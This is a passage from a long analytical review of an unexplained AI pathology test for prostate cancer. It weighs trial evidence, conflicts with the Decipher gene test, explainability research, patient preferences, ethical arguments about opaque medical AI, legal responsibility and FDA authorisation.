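BALANCE is closer to the kind of trial the image test needs. It enrolled 295 men whose PSA was rising after prostate surgery and gave them radiotherapy with six months of either apalutamide or a placebo. A gene-expression test called PAM50, first developed for breast cancer, classed 127 tumours as "luminal B" and 168 as other types. The trial compared the same two treatments in both tumour groups, and neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The table shows the five-year results from ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* (2025).

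| Outcome at five years | Tumour type | Placebo | Apalutamide | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without progression | Luminal B | 53.9% | 72.4% | 18.5 |
| Alive without progression | Other | 71.1% | 70.2% | −0.9 |
| Alive without metastasis | Luminal B | 81.8% | 94.7% | 12.9 |
| Alive without metastasis | Other | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.6 |

ASTRO, the American radiation oncologists' society, gives a P value for each tumour type but no test of whether the effect differs between them. The effect on progression differs by 19.4 percentage points between the types. A rough calculation, assuming equal-sized arms and complete follow-up, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 41 points. The difference could therefore be due to chance, although an analysis of when each cancer progressed could be more precise than one based on these percentages.

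Daniel Spratt, who led both BALANCE and the 2023 study of the image test, told ASTRO that the results make a larger trial unlikely because enrolling patients might be unethical. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 127 men with luminal B tumours. NRG Oncology, which ran BALANCE, has since looked at genetic testing in SPPORT, another trial of hormone therapy, and describes the result more cautiously as a "potential role". According to The ASCO Post's *Biomarker-Driven Apalutamide Therapy for Patients With Recurrent Prostate Cancer*, BALANCE received money from the maker of apalutamide and from Veracyte, which makes Decipher.

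A chance result is also less likely for the gene marker than for an unexplained score with the same P value, because researchers already had reason to think that luminal B tumours grow quickly and depend on male hormones. However, BALANCE shows that a prospective test of a predictive marker is feasible in prostate cancer. It produced a result with a median follow-up of five years, partly because it counted rising PSA as an event instead of waiting for metastases.

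### Deaths after an unexplained alert

A large randomised trial has tested whether an unexplained prediction can save lives, though its network read electrocardiograms, which are waveforms rather than images. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 doctors. In one arm, doctors received the network's report and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. High risk meant above the 95th percentile of risk in an earlier reference population, a threshold that about 10% of the trial's patients exceeded.

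Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm died, compared with 4.3% in the control arm (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The difference came mainly from patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69), who received more intensive care when their doctors got a warning.

The most striking result, the difference in deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients, is also the least certain. The death rate was 0.2% in the alert arm and 2.4% in the control arm. If a tenth of each arm was high-risk, that is about 2 deaths compared with 19. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. Many of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

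Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. In the control arm, a high score was also associated with deaths from cancer and sepsis, so the network had probably detected general illness as well as heart disease. Doctors did not need to know which illness had raised a patient's score, because they could examine the patient and order tests to find a treatable problem. They cannot check a negative result from the hormone-therapy test this way, because no examination will show whether ADT would have helped the man. The alert trial is therefore good evidence for using unexplained scores to direct doctors' attention, but weaker evidence for using them to withhold a drug.

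The same doctors treated patients in both arms, which makes the size of the effect harder to judge. They may have become more watchful with everyone, which would hide some of the benefit. Or they may have given patients with warnings intensive-care beds that would otherwise have gone to patients without warnings, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Another trial of AI-read electrocardiograms found no reduction in deaths within 30 days. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a network meant to find hospital patients whose hearts pump weakly. The network helped with this main task, as doctors newly diagnosed the condition in about 1.5% of patients with the AI and 1.1% without it. Doctors ordered heart ultrasound scans for about 17% of patients in each arm. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients with the AI and 4.5%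 without it had died, a hazard ratio of 1.00. In a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the alert trial was the only randomised study to report a mortality benefit as its main outcome.

### The prostate score in British patients

Doctors need to know that a score works on their own patients before they act on it. Anna Wilkins of the Institute of Cancer Research in London presented an external validation of Artera's prognostic model in CHHiP, a British trial that compared radiotherapy schedules. UroToday reports that the team ran a locked version of the model on slides from 1,797 men, 97% of those whose slides a specialist had re-examined. Median follow-up was 14.3 years.

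The model classed 783 men as low risk, 885 as intermediate and 129 as high. The rate of recurrence was 1.9 times as high in the intermediate group as in the low-risk group, and 5.1 times as high in the high-risk group. Adding the score to the British or American risk categories also improved predictions of recurrence and metastasis. Those categories depend on a pathologist's grade, but the grade group changed in 52% of cases when the specialist re-examined the CHHiP slides under newer guidelines.

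This is strong evidence that the prognostic score ranks men correctly in another country. It does not show who benefits from ADT, because CHHiP did not randomise that treatment. Hazard ratios also do not show whether the predicted risks are accurate, and men and their doctors base decisions on those risks.

### What men decide after seeing the result

The Australian study, ASTuTE, records whether each man and his doctor want ADT before and after they see the test report. Wegener and colleagues report that 55 of the first 200 men (27.5%) changed their decision. Of the 74 men who had planned to have ADT, 52 decided against it. Of the 126 who had planned to go without, 3 decided to have it. The number planning to have ADT fell from 74 to 25.

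Wegener and colleagues report that 85.5% of final decisions agreed with the predictive result, but 85% of the men tested negative, so refusing ADT to everybody would have produced almost the same agreement. When the unexplained score conflicted with a man's plan, he was much more likely to follow it if doing so meant avoiding an unpleasant drug. Of the 59 men who planned to have ADT and tested negative, 49 (83%) gave it up, whereas only 1 of the 15 who planned to go without it and tested positive changed his mind.

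That may have been reasonable, because the same report gave most of them a low risk of metastasis. The median ten-year risk was 2.6% in men with unfavourable cancer and 1.7% in the rest. In UroToday's *Discussion Between Expert Clinicians and Patients* (2025), Jonathan Tward, a radiation oncologist at the University of Utah, said that most men accept the side effects of hormone therapy if it lowers their absolute risk by 5 percentage points, which is impossible for a man whose total risk is 2.6%. Much of the change in ASTuTE may therefore have come from the prognostic number, and less from the predictive result.

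The study also had no control group, and some men might have changed their minds after any second consultation. Wegener and colleagues note that doctors may have been more inclined to withhold ADT because they were taking part in a trial of the test, and that the study did not fully record the men's other illnesses. Artera collaborated on the study, and two of its employees are co-authors.

ASTuTE will include 800 men and measure outcomes at five years. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker*, expect disease control to remain high among men spared ADT. It probably will, but this would be weak evidence that the test chose the right men. If 26% of the 800 forgo ADT, as in the first 200, that is 208 men. If their ten-year risk of metastasis is 2.6% and ADT has the average relative benefit seen in RTOG 9408, it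 would have prevented about two metastases among them. A trial without a comparison group could not detect two additional metastases. Even a randomised trial would need about 1,900 such men in each arm, followed for ten years, to measure the difference to within 1 percentage point.

The model classed 34% of men as positive in RTOG 9408, almost exactly what its cut-off implied, but only 15% in ASTuTE. *Evaluating the Correlation between Genomic Classifier and Digital Pathology-Based Multi-Modal AI Biomarkers* reported 10 positives among 75 men (13%) at the University of Maryland. This low share deserves more attention than it has received. Wegener and colleagues treat it as an opportunity to spare more men ADT, but it could also be a sign of distribution shift.

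The patients may differ, since all the men in ASTuTE had intermediate-risk cancer, while RTOG 9408 also enrolled others. However, risk categories were similar in men who tested positive and negative in RTOG 9408, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The slides may differ too. ASTuTE scans one slide per man, whereas the data behind the prognostic model averaged almost three. If the slides explain the gap, some men who would have tested positive in the old trial now test negative and miss a drug that would help them. Artera could check this by scanning several slides from each man and seeing how often the result changes.

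Researchers have only begun to collect American evidence on treatment decisions. Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026) reports that Artera enrolled the first man in a national registry in August 2026. The registry will record changes in treatment and in doctors' confidence. It does not assign anyone to a treatment, so, like ASTuTE, it can show how doctors and patients use the test but not whether patients benefit.

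### When two tests disagree

Many American men have both the image test and Decipher, and the results often conflict. Olabumuyi and colleagues compared the two tests for deciding whether to use short-term ADT, with the Decipher cut-off from the GUIDANCE trial. The table shows the number of men with each combination of results.

| Decipher score | Image test positive for ADT benefit | Image test negative |
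|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 (candidates for less treatment) | 9 | 44 |
| 0.4 or above (candidates for more treatment) | 1 | 21 |

Olabumuyi and colleagues report that the Decipher score and the image result agreed in 30 of 75 men (40%). But if a high Decipher score and a positive image result both favour treatment, their table shows agreement in 45 men (60%) and disagreement in 30. That fits the figure of about 60% that Efstathiou gives in UroToday's *Genomic Classifiers and AI for Personalizing Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy* (2026).

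Even 60% agreement is below the roughly 65% expected from two unrelated tests with these proportions of positive results, which would agree mostly because both would usually be negative. Nine of the ten men with a positive image result had a low Decipher score. With so few positives, chance may explain some of this, but there is no sign that the tests identify the same men.

Other estimates of the conflict vary because people count it differently. Sutera found that the two tests' prognostic risk groups matched in 39.7% of men with localised cancer. Moffitt Cancer Center's *Two Sides of the Same Coin in Prostate Cancer Care* estimates that the tools conflict in 10% to 15% of patients. In the Maryland data, the three risk groups matched in 37% of men, while 21% were low risk on the image test but high risk on Decipher.

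A conflict between the two tests need not mean that either is wrong. Decipher was designed to measure how dangerous a cancer is, and a dangerous cancer may respond poorly to ADT. But the RTOG 0815 analysis in The Cancer Letter also supports using Decipher to predict benefit from short-term ADT, which is what the image test predicts. Both tests could then be right only if each identifies men who benefit and whom the other misses. In that case, the phrase "will likely not benefit" on an image report would be wrong for some men with high Decipher scores.

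Specialists disagree about what to do when two tests conflict. In UroToday's 2025 discussion, Ashley Ross, a urologist at Northwestern University, advised leaning towards the higher-risk result. Ross regarded a high Artera score as bad news but a low one as uninformative for men considering no treatment, because all the men in the studies had been treated. Tward preferred to look for other evidence, such as an MRI scan or the PSA level relative to prostate size, and estimated that each test is right about 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, two such tests would disagree in 32% of men, so even fairly good tests would often conflict.

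The choice of rule greatly affects how many men would receive ADT. In the Maryland group of 75 men, 10 would receive it if every man with a positive image result were treated, and 22 would if every man with a high Decipher score were treated. Applying Ross's approach to this decision would raise the number to 31, while requiring both tests to favour treatment would reduce it to 1. No study has compared the outcomes of these rules.

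Ross also objected that "we don't know what it's looking at", and that Artera uses different algorithms for different outcomes, so success at one task is little reassurance about another. Not knowing the feature makes it harder to resolve a conflict between the image score and other evidence. When a scan and a blood test disagree, a doctor can often work out which one is misleading, for instance because an infection has raised the PSA, but the doctor can judge the image score only by its record. In the *APCCC 2026* talk, Efstathiou suggested picking the test validated for the decision in question, translating its result into an absolute benefit, and acting with confidence only where the evidence fits. In *Do you add ADT to RT*, on the doctors' forum theMednet, a radiation oncologist answering a question about this conflict wrote that it comes up frequently.

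### Whether explanations help clinicians

Explanations might let clinicians notice when a model is wrong, but the experiments so far are discouraging. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised study using written patient cases, found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Accuracy was 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but this further gain was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice because the map was shown third.

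People may still like explanations that do not make them more accurate. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians gave high ratings for trust and understanding to Grad-CAM, the method whose maps matched radiologists' outlines poorly in the X-ray experiments described earlier. Greater trust is useful only if the model is reliable. By the review's assessment, only eight of its studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, so better research could change these findings. None of these experiments involved a feature that experts could not recognise, and a map of such a feature would give them even less to check.

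### What patients say they want

When researchers ask the public to weigh accuracy against explanation, the answer depends on how they ask. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain with 36 members in all. Asked to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% and 92% of jurors chose accuracy in the two medical scenarios. They preferred explanations in other areas, such as criminal justice.

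*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper, contrasts the juries' views with those of dermatology patients surveyed by Haggenmüller and colleagues. Explainability weighed more in the patients' preferences than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%), and the gap was wider among patients who had used AI before. Of the patients surveyed, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

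The two methods measure different things. The jurors faced a direct trade-off, while the survey inferred how much each attribute mattered from choices between several options. The survey's weights depend on how widely each attribute varies among the options. If accuracy ranges only from 90% to 95%, for example, it will seem unimportant even to people who would never accept 60%. The jurors' choice is closer to the one posed by an unknown feature, where no explanation is available and the alternative is a less accurate decision. But their scenarios assumed that the accuracy was known, and a man considering ADT cannot be sure of it.

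Familiarity with AI does not have a consistent effect either. In the survey *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of patients were positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The figure was 79.7% among self-described AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. People who said they knew more were thus more favourable to AI in general, while the dermatology patients with more experience of it placed more weight on explanations, though the same person could hold both attitudes.

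Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In ASTuTE, the share of patients who wanted ADT fell from 30% to 12% after they saw a report based on features that nobody could describe. Doctors' preference for ADT fell further, from 46% to 15%. Neither group appears to have disregarded the result for lack of an explanation, though most of these men were learning that they could avoid a drug they already did not want.

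## Ethical arguments: whether proven performance is enough without an explanation

Most of the men in ASTuTE ended up with a treatment choice that matched a report whose basis nobody could describe. Experts have not settled whether it was ethical for their doctors to offer them such a report. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found no consensus or trend. It helps to separate the question of whether a doctor may believe an unexplained score from the question of whether the doctor may act on it.

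### Results before reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for unexplained systems in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, wrote largely in reply. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors should prefer whatever does most for their patients' health.
2. Medicine understands the causes of disease only in part, so a careful test of whether something works is often more reliable than a theory of why it works.
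3. Some systems that nobody can explain are more accurate than the ones people can explain.
4. Therefore, where tests have shown an unexplained system to be more accurate, doctors should not reject it for lack of an explanation.

Medical history gives good reasons to trust tests over theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who did not. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know how lithium steadies mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because lower accuracy puts patients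 at risk unless some other benefit makes up for it.

The claim about accuracy is more doubtful. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explainable models can often match unexplained ones, even on some image tasks. The 2025 review answers with a point from mathematics. If E is the set of explainable models and F the set of all models, then E is part of F, so

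best performance in E ≤ best performance in F

This is true of the best possible model, but developers have to choose a model using limited data. The same training procedure can produce sound and fragile models with equal test scores. Requiring an explanation may exclude some of the fragile ones, so whether this requirement reduces accuracy has to be tested for each task.

London also argues that doctors should use a system only for the task on which researchers have validated it, and that trials should first compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. In one of London's examples, a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used the score to decide who needed intensive care would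 have kept them out of it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could correct by hand. London replies that the network accurately predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task.

London is right about that, and treating a prognostic score as predictive is the same mistake. But people could spot the problem because asthma was named in the patient's record. If the network had picked up the same information from an unnamed texture in a chest X-ray, nobody would have known what to object to. London's demand for trials therefore matters even more when the feature is unknown.

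### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Doctors rightly prescribe drugs of unknown mechanism once trials have shown that they work, and aspirin and lithium are the usual examples in this debate. By the same argument, doctors may use an unexplained score once it has passed such trials. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the score is like such a drug in every way that matters.

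Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, and Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that its mechanism is also constant over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Locking a model removes this difference, but the conditions in which it is used can still change. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that has learned to diagnose more serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm keeps making the same diagnosis, and some patients have surgery they do not need. A locked prostate score could go wrong in a similar way if a laboratory changed its scanner or stain, or if a different group of men started coming for biopsies.

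A drug's benefit, like the performance of an image-based score, can vary between populations, but the manufacturer can at least check that each batch contains the right substance. The nearest equivalent for a score is rescanning old slides, which tests the equipment but doesn't show whether the patients have changed.

Unlike a drug, which acts on the body, a score affects a patient only by changing a treatment decision. A negative result makes no difference to a man who had already refused ADT, but it may lead another man to go without a drug he needed. A trial that uses a score to guide care therefore tests the score together with the available treatments and the people who choose between them.

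The philosopher Berman Chan objects to the comparison for another reason. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but knows why this patient should have it. The patient has unstable moods, the trials included similar people, and the drug helped a known proportion of them. A doctor who passes on an unexplained recommendation may not know which facts about the patient affected it. Bjerring and Busch make much the same point in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*.

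The 2025 review replies that the doctor can compare the patient with the people whose data trained the model. A better comparison would be with the people in the trial that validated the model. For the hormone-therapy test, a doctor can look up the ages, tumour stages and PSA levels of the men in RTOG 9408, and how each score group fared with and without ADT. The psychiatrist knows roughly the same things about lithium, but can also re-examine the patient to check the diagnosis, whereas no oncologist can look at a slide and check that it belongs in the negative group.

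Chan would allow doctors to use unexplained systems when they can confirm the advice independently, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. A positive result for ADT partly meets the first condition, because ADT reduces metastases on average, which gives doctors some reason to add it apart from the score. A negative result meets neither condition, because only the score supports leaving out a drug that works on average, and a man whose cancer has not spread has a great deal to lose.

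Chan also considers patient care. An explanation can help someone accept a frightening diagnosis, and patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to their treatment. These are good reasons to answer questions. But a man considering ADT will mostly want to know how likely it is to help, what it will do to him and how sure the doctor is, and the doctor can answer these questions without knowing the mechanism.

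The review compares unexplained systems with clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison fairly shows that doctors often act on weak evidence, but weak evidence is a different problem from a missing explanation. A doctor who reads in a guideline that men with a certain Gleason score should have ADT can check the patient's grade, ask why the grade matters and disagree with the recommendation.

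### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue without relying on a comparison with drugs that a doctor is justified in believing a result, even one that nobody can explain, if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. People can establish this from outside the program, by testing it against known answers, checking that its results are robust, looking at its record in use and drawing on expert judgement. They add that using a second program to explain the first only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that the second program can be trusted.

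A good test result is not enough to make a process reliable in this sense. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their ID photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 photographs. As a check, the scientists retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. Durán still regards the network as unreliable. The check showed that the original labels were related to something in the photographs, but not that this was criminality. A network that had learned a difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken would also have passed.

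Reliability is also harder to establish for treatment benefit than for diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a network was right to classify a mole as melanoma, so researchers can count its mistakes. But they can't see how a man treated with ADT would have fared without it, so they can only compare groups. In RTOG 9408, ADT prevented metastasis in about 10 of every 100 men with a positive result, and the other 90 gained nothing on that measure. Artera's statement that a man with a positive result will "likely benefit" is true only if a lower risk counts as a benefit.

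A long record of use would not settle the question either, because a man who takes an unnecessary drug and stays well looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues point out that randomised trials are needed to reveal that an algorithm is causing overtreatment.

Two expert groups have since tried to define when trust in medical AI is justified. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that its panel agreed people should promote only well-grounded trust. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025) warns against defining trustworthiness by technical criteria alone. That warning applies to an unexplained score, because its users depend on other people to watch for faults, report them and withdraw the test if necessary.

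### Shared decisions and informed consent

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. Bjerring and Busch go further and argue that opaque systems undermine the way doctors and patients should make decisions:

1. Patients should be able to make informed, rational decisions together with their doctors.
2. To do this, they need to understand why the doctor recommends one option over another.
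3. A doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot tell them why.
4. Therefore, relying on opaque systems conflicts with shared decision-making.

Bjerring and Busch also assume that doctors have a duty to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. Under that assumption, doctors cannot easily escape the conflict by ignoring the system.

Their example is an invented patient called Mary. A network estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. In a second version of the case, the network ranks surgery to remove both breasts well above the hormonal treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but cannot explain why the hormonal treatment ranks so low.

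Mary's situation is troubling, but she lacks both an explanation and good evidence that surgery would work better for her. Bjerring and Busch specify that researchers could hardly test the network's predictions in a controlled experiment. If a randomised trial had compared the two treatments in women with scores like hers, the doctor could tell her how many in each group had survived. Most people in her position would learn more from those numbers than from a description of the network's reasoning. Members of the British citizens' juries also preferred accuracy to explanation in medical scenarios.

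Consent to treatment has never depended on a full explanation. The 2025 review cites an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom for which they receive no biomedical explanation, and doctors treat many of them anyway. What a patient does need is the evidence, the error rates and the alternatives. If the 71-year-old man in the opening example tested negative, his doctor could tell him the following:

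- About 7 in 100 men with this result in an old trial developed metastases within 15 years, whether or not they had ADT.
- The trial was too small to rule out that ADT spares as many as 4 in 100 such men a metastasis.
- No second trial has confirmed the result, and his slide may differ from the slides in the trial.
- Nobody knows what in his biopsy produced the result.
- He could decide by his overall risk instead, or have a gene test, which might point the other way.

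The fourth item belongs on the list even though it explains nothing, because the patient learns from it that his doctor cannot check the result against his tumour.

Even when a system's performance is proven, a patient who gets no explanation for its recommendation has no way to notice that he is an exception. If he knew that the recommendation depended on the size of his tumour, for example, he could point out that a later scan gave a different size. An explanation matters most for patients who differ from those in the trial that tested the system.

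An unexplained recommendation can also hide a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy to a patient who cannot tell whether it assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. The cut-off in the hormone-therapy test contains a similar judgement, because its developers chose it on statistical grounds without considering how much benefit a man would want in return for the side effects. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should present several options with their risks instead of a single recommendation. For ADT, the test report could give each man's estimated risk with and without the drug and let him choose the cut-off. Doctors could offer this choice without understanding the feature, but they would need much better evidence about how the benefit changes with the test score.

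### Whether understanding leads to better care

Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations matter because of their practical effects. A system helps patients only through what people do with its output, and people may ignore or misuse advice they don't understand. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they don't.

Suppose that doctors working alone choose the right treatment for 75 of 100 patients, an explainable system for 85 and an unexplained one for 90. Doctors follow the explainable system 90% of the time but the unexplained one only half the time, and they are no better than chance at telling when either is wrong. The number of patients who receive the right treatment is then

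explainable: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75 = 84

unexplained: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5

The argument is valid, but researchers have to check for each test whether doctors behave this way. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which experts rejected good advice from algorithms, especially algorithms they found opaque. In ASTuTE, however, doctors readily changed their minds about ADT after seeing an unexplained report, so reluctance to follow the score was not the main problem. The opposite danger, which Véliz and colleagues call automation complacency, seems at least as likely there. Explanations may not protect against it, since they did not help clinicians notice a biased model in the experiment with written cases.

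Hatherley and colleagues also report that some pathologists did not require high accuracy from an AI system, because they only wanted it to point out areas for them to examine. That works only if they can recognise the feature, so examining the area would not help them with an unknown one.

Critics of unexplained systems don't agree on whether explanations added afterwards would help. Hatherley and colleagues thought in 2023 that the methods for producing them were not yet good enough, but Hatherley and Bjerring were among the philosophers who defended these methods in 2025. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) reports that such explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are presented and interpreted.

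London and Hatherley's team disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to always preferring explainable systems and Hatherley's team to always preferring accurate ones, but both positions allow the use of an unexplained score that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial of real care. They differ more over what to do before such a trial exists, and there is none yet in prostate cancer.

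### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. The prediction does not settle whether to treat at once, because the doctors disagree about which mistake is worse.

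For ADT, it is possible to work out how much confidence a man would need in the score. Let w be the number of courses of ADT that he considers a fair price for preventing one metastasis. Suppose that 1,000 men with a negative result go without ADT. If the estimates from RTOG 9408 are exactly right, about 5 of them develop a metastasis that ADT would have prevented. If the score does not predict benefit at all, the number is about 26. Measured in courses of ADT, the net gain from sparing these men is 1,000 − 5w in the first case and 1,000 − 26w in the second. If p is the probability that the score really is predictive, and these are the only two possibilities, leaving out ADT is the better choice when

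p > (26w − 1,000) / 21w

| Courses of ADT worth one metastasis (w) | Net gain if the score is predictive | Net gain if it is not | Confidence needed to leave out ADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 480 | None |
| 50 | 750 | −300 | 29% |
| 100 | 500 | −1,600 | 76% |
| 200 | 0 | −4,200 | 100% |

The same result can be good enough for one man and not for another. If a man wants ADT only when it lowers his risk by at least 5 percentage points, as Tward's remark about his patients suggests, his w is 20. He could leave out ADT even if the score were not predictive, because his risk is low enough. A man with a w of 100 should want much stronger evidence than one trial has provided before leaving it out.

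Adding ADT after a positive result requires less confidence. In 1,000 positive men, ADT would prevent about 105 metastases if the score is predictive and about 50 if it is not. Even in the worse case, a man with a w of 20 would break even, because trials have shown that ADT works on average and men who test positive have a higher risk to begin with. If the treatment were instead a toxic drug with no proven average benefit and the score were worthless, patients would suffer the side effects without benefit. The evidence for adding such a drug would therefore need to be at least as strong as the evidence for leaving out ADT.

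When two treatments are equally effective on average and have similar side effects, choosing between them with a worthless score does no more harm than tossing a coin. Fairly weak evidence might then justify using a score, as long as the patient knows how weak the evidence is. The score could still do harm if it tended to favour the worse treatment for each patient, for example because a new scanner had reversed its relationship with benefit. But patients also lose least by joining a randomised trial in this situation, so doctors have little excuse for not testing the score in one.

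Whether a treatment decision can be reversed also matters. A knee replacement can't be undone. A man who starts 28 months of ADT can stop early if new evidence appears, though some of the harm may last. A man who goes without it can start later, but by then the cancer may have spread.

The amount of evidence a new score needs depends partly on the quality of the existing method. A network that replaced the antibody stain for oestrogen receptors would need very strong evidence, because the stain already identifies women who benefit from hormone-blocking drugs. A network that replaced the X-ray grade for knee arthritis would need less, because no trial has shown that the grade identifies who gains most from surgery. It would still need a good deal of evidence, because surgery is permanent.

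Patients harmed by a mistake often cannot discover it. If a man who went without ADT develops a metastasis eight years later, nobody can tell whether ADT would have prevented it. The company has still sold a test, and the health system has still saved the price of a drug. Patient complaints will not reveal such errors, so someone has to look for them in groups of patients.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe an American insurance algorithm that was biased against Black patients. Researchers uncovered the bias from large, detailed datasets without seeing the algorithm's reasoning, although Yoon and colleagues think that seeing it would have made the work much easier. RTOG 9408 included too few Black men even to check whether the hormone-therapy score works as well for them.

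### Responsibility when a patient is harmed

Some critics fear that opaque systems leave nobody responsible, because people can be held responsible for a decision only if they understand the reasons for it, and a doctor who follows an unexplained score does not. Durán and Jongsma reject this, arguing that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners even though most could not explain how the machines work. According to the 2025 review, that comparison is weak because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. Even so, a doctor can be responsible for choosing to rely on a test without being able to explain its result.

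An explanation affects how much blame a doctor deserves for an AI system's mistake. Yoon and colleagues compare two doctors whose AI system mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator is sent home. Only the first doctor could see that the system's reasoning was faulty, so the first is more to blame. In the second case, more of the responsibility may fall on the people who developed and validated the system. Doctors and companies therefore have conflicting interests over explanations, which move some of the blame from the company to the doctor.

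The courts have little experience with such cases. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 lawsuit over a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs. A decision-support program had recommended them, although she had a medical reason not to take them. A medical expert argued that the doctor had failed as a "learned intermediary", someone who should stand between a product and the patient and prevent harm. The court initially ruled for the doctor and the software company, partly because the expert did not know enough about programming, but the ruling was overturned on appeal. That doctor could have checked whether the drugs were safe for the patient, but nobody knows how courts would apply the same principle to a feature that no doctor can check. In 2026, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* still described responsibility for such harm as incompletely resolved.

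A reasonable rule is to hold people responsible for the faults they could have found. A doctor who follows a negative result should have checked that the test was meant for this kind of patient, told him about its limits and considered any evidence against the result. The laboratory should have made sure its scanner gives the same scores as the one in the trial. The company should watch for warning signs, such as the unexpectedly low share of positive results in ASTuTE. If a man is harmed because nobody investigated such a sign, it would be unfair to blame his doctor.

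A doctor who overrides the score also needs a reason. The doctor cannot say that the feature looks wrong, but might cite a gene test, a scan or the patient's wishes. A doctor who ignores the result out of a general dislike of unexplained tests may be losing useful information. In both cases, it is fair to judge the decision by whether it was reasonable given what the doctor knew, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly.

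Compensation is harder to win, because civil courts in Britain and the United States generally ask whether a mistake more likely than not caused the harm. If the estimates from RTOG 9408 are right, ADT would have prevented only about 7% of the metastases in men who tested negative and went without it. If the score did not predict benefit at all, the figure would still be only about 36%, so a man who went without ADT because of a negative result and developed a metastasis would probably fail to prove that the test had harmed him. Among men who tested positive and went without ADT, the figure is about 73%. A doctor who overrides a positive result therefore runs a much greater legal risk than one who follows a negative result, even if the score is worthless.

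## What regulators, guidelines and payers have accepted

Few doctors have time to work through the evidence behind a score, so most rely on institutions that have. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, guideline panels advise doctors on using them, and insurers decide what to pay for. All three have evaluated Artera's tests, but the FDA reviewed only part of what the company sells.

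### The FDA's authorisation

On 31 July 2025, FDA (2025) authorised software called ArteraAI Prostate after a 248-day review. The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The software estimates the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer in men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread. The authorisation does not cover any prediction of who benefits from androgen deprivation therapy (ADT).

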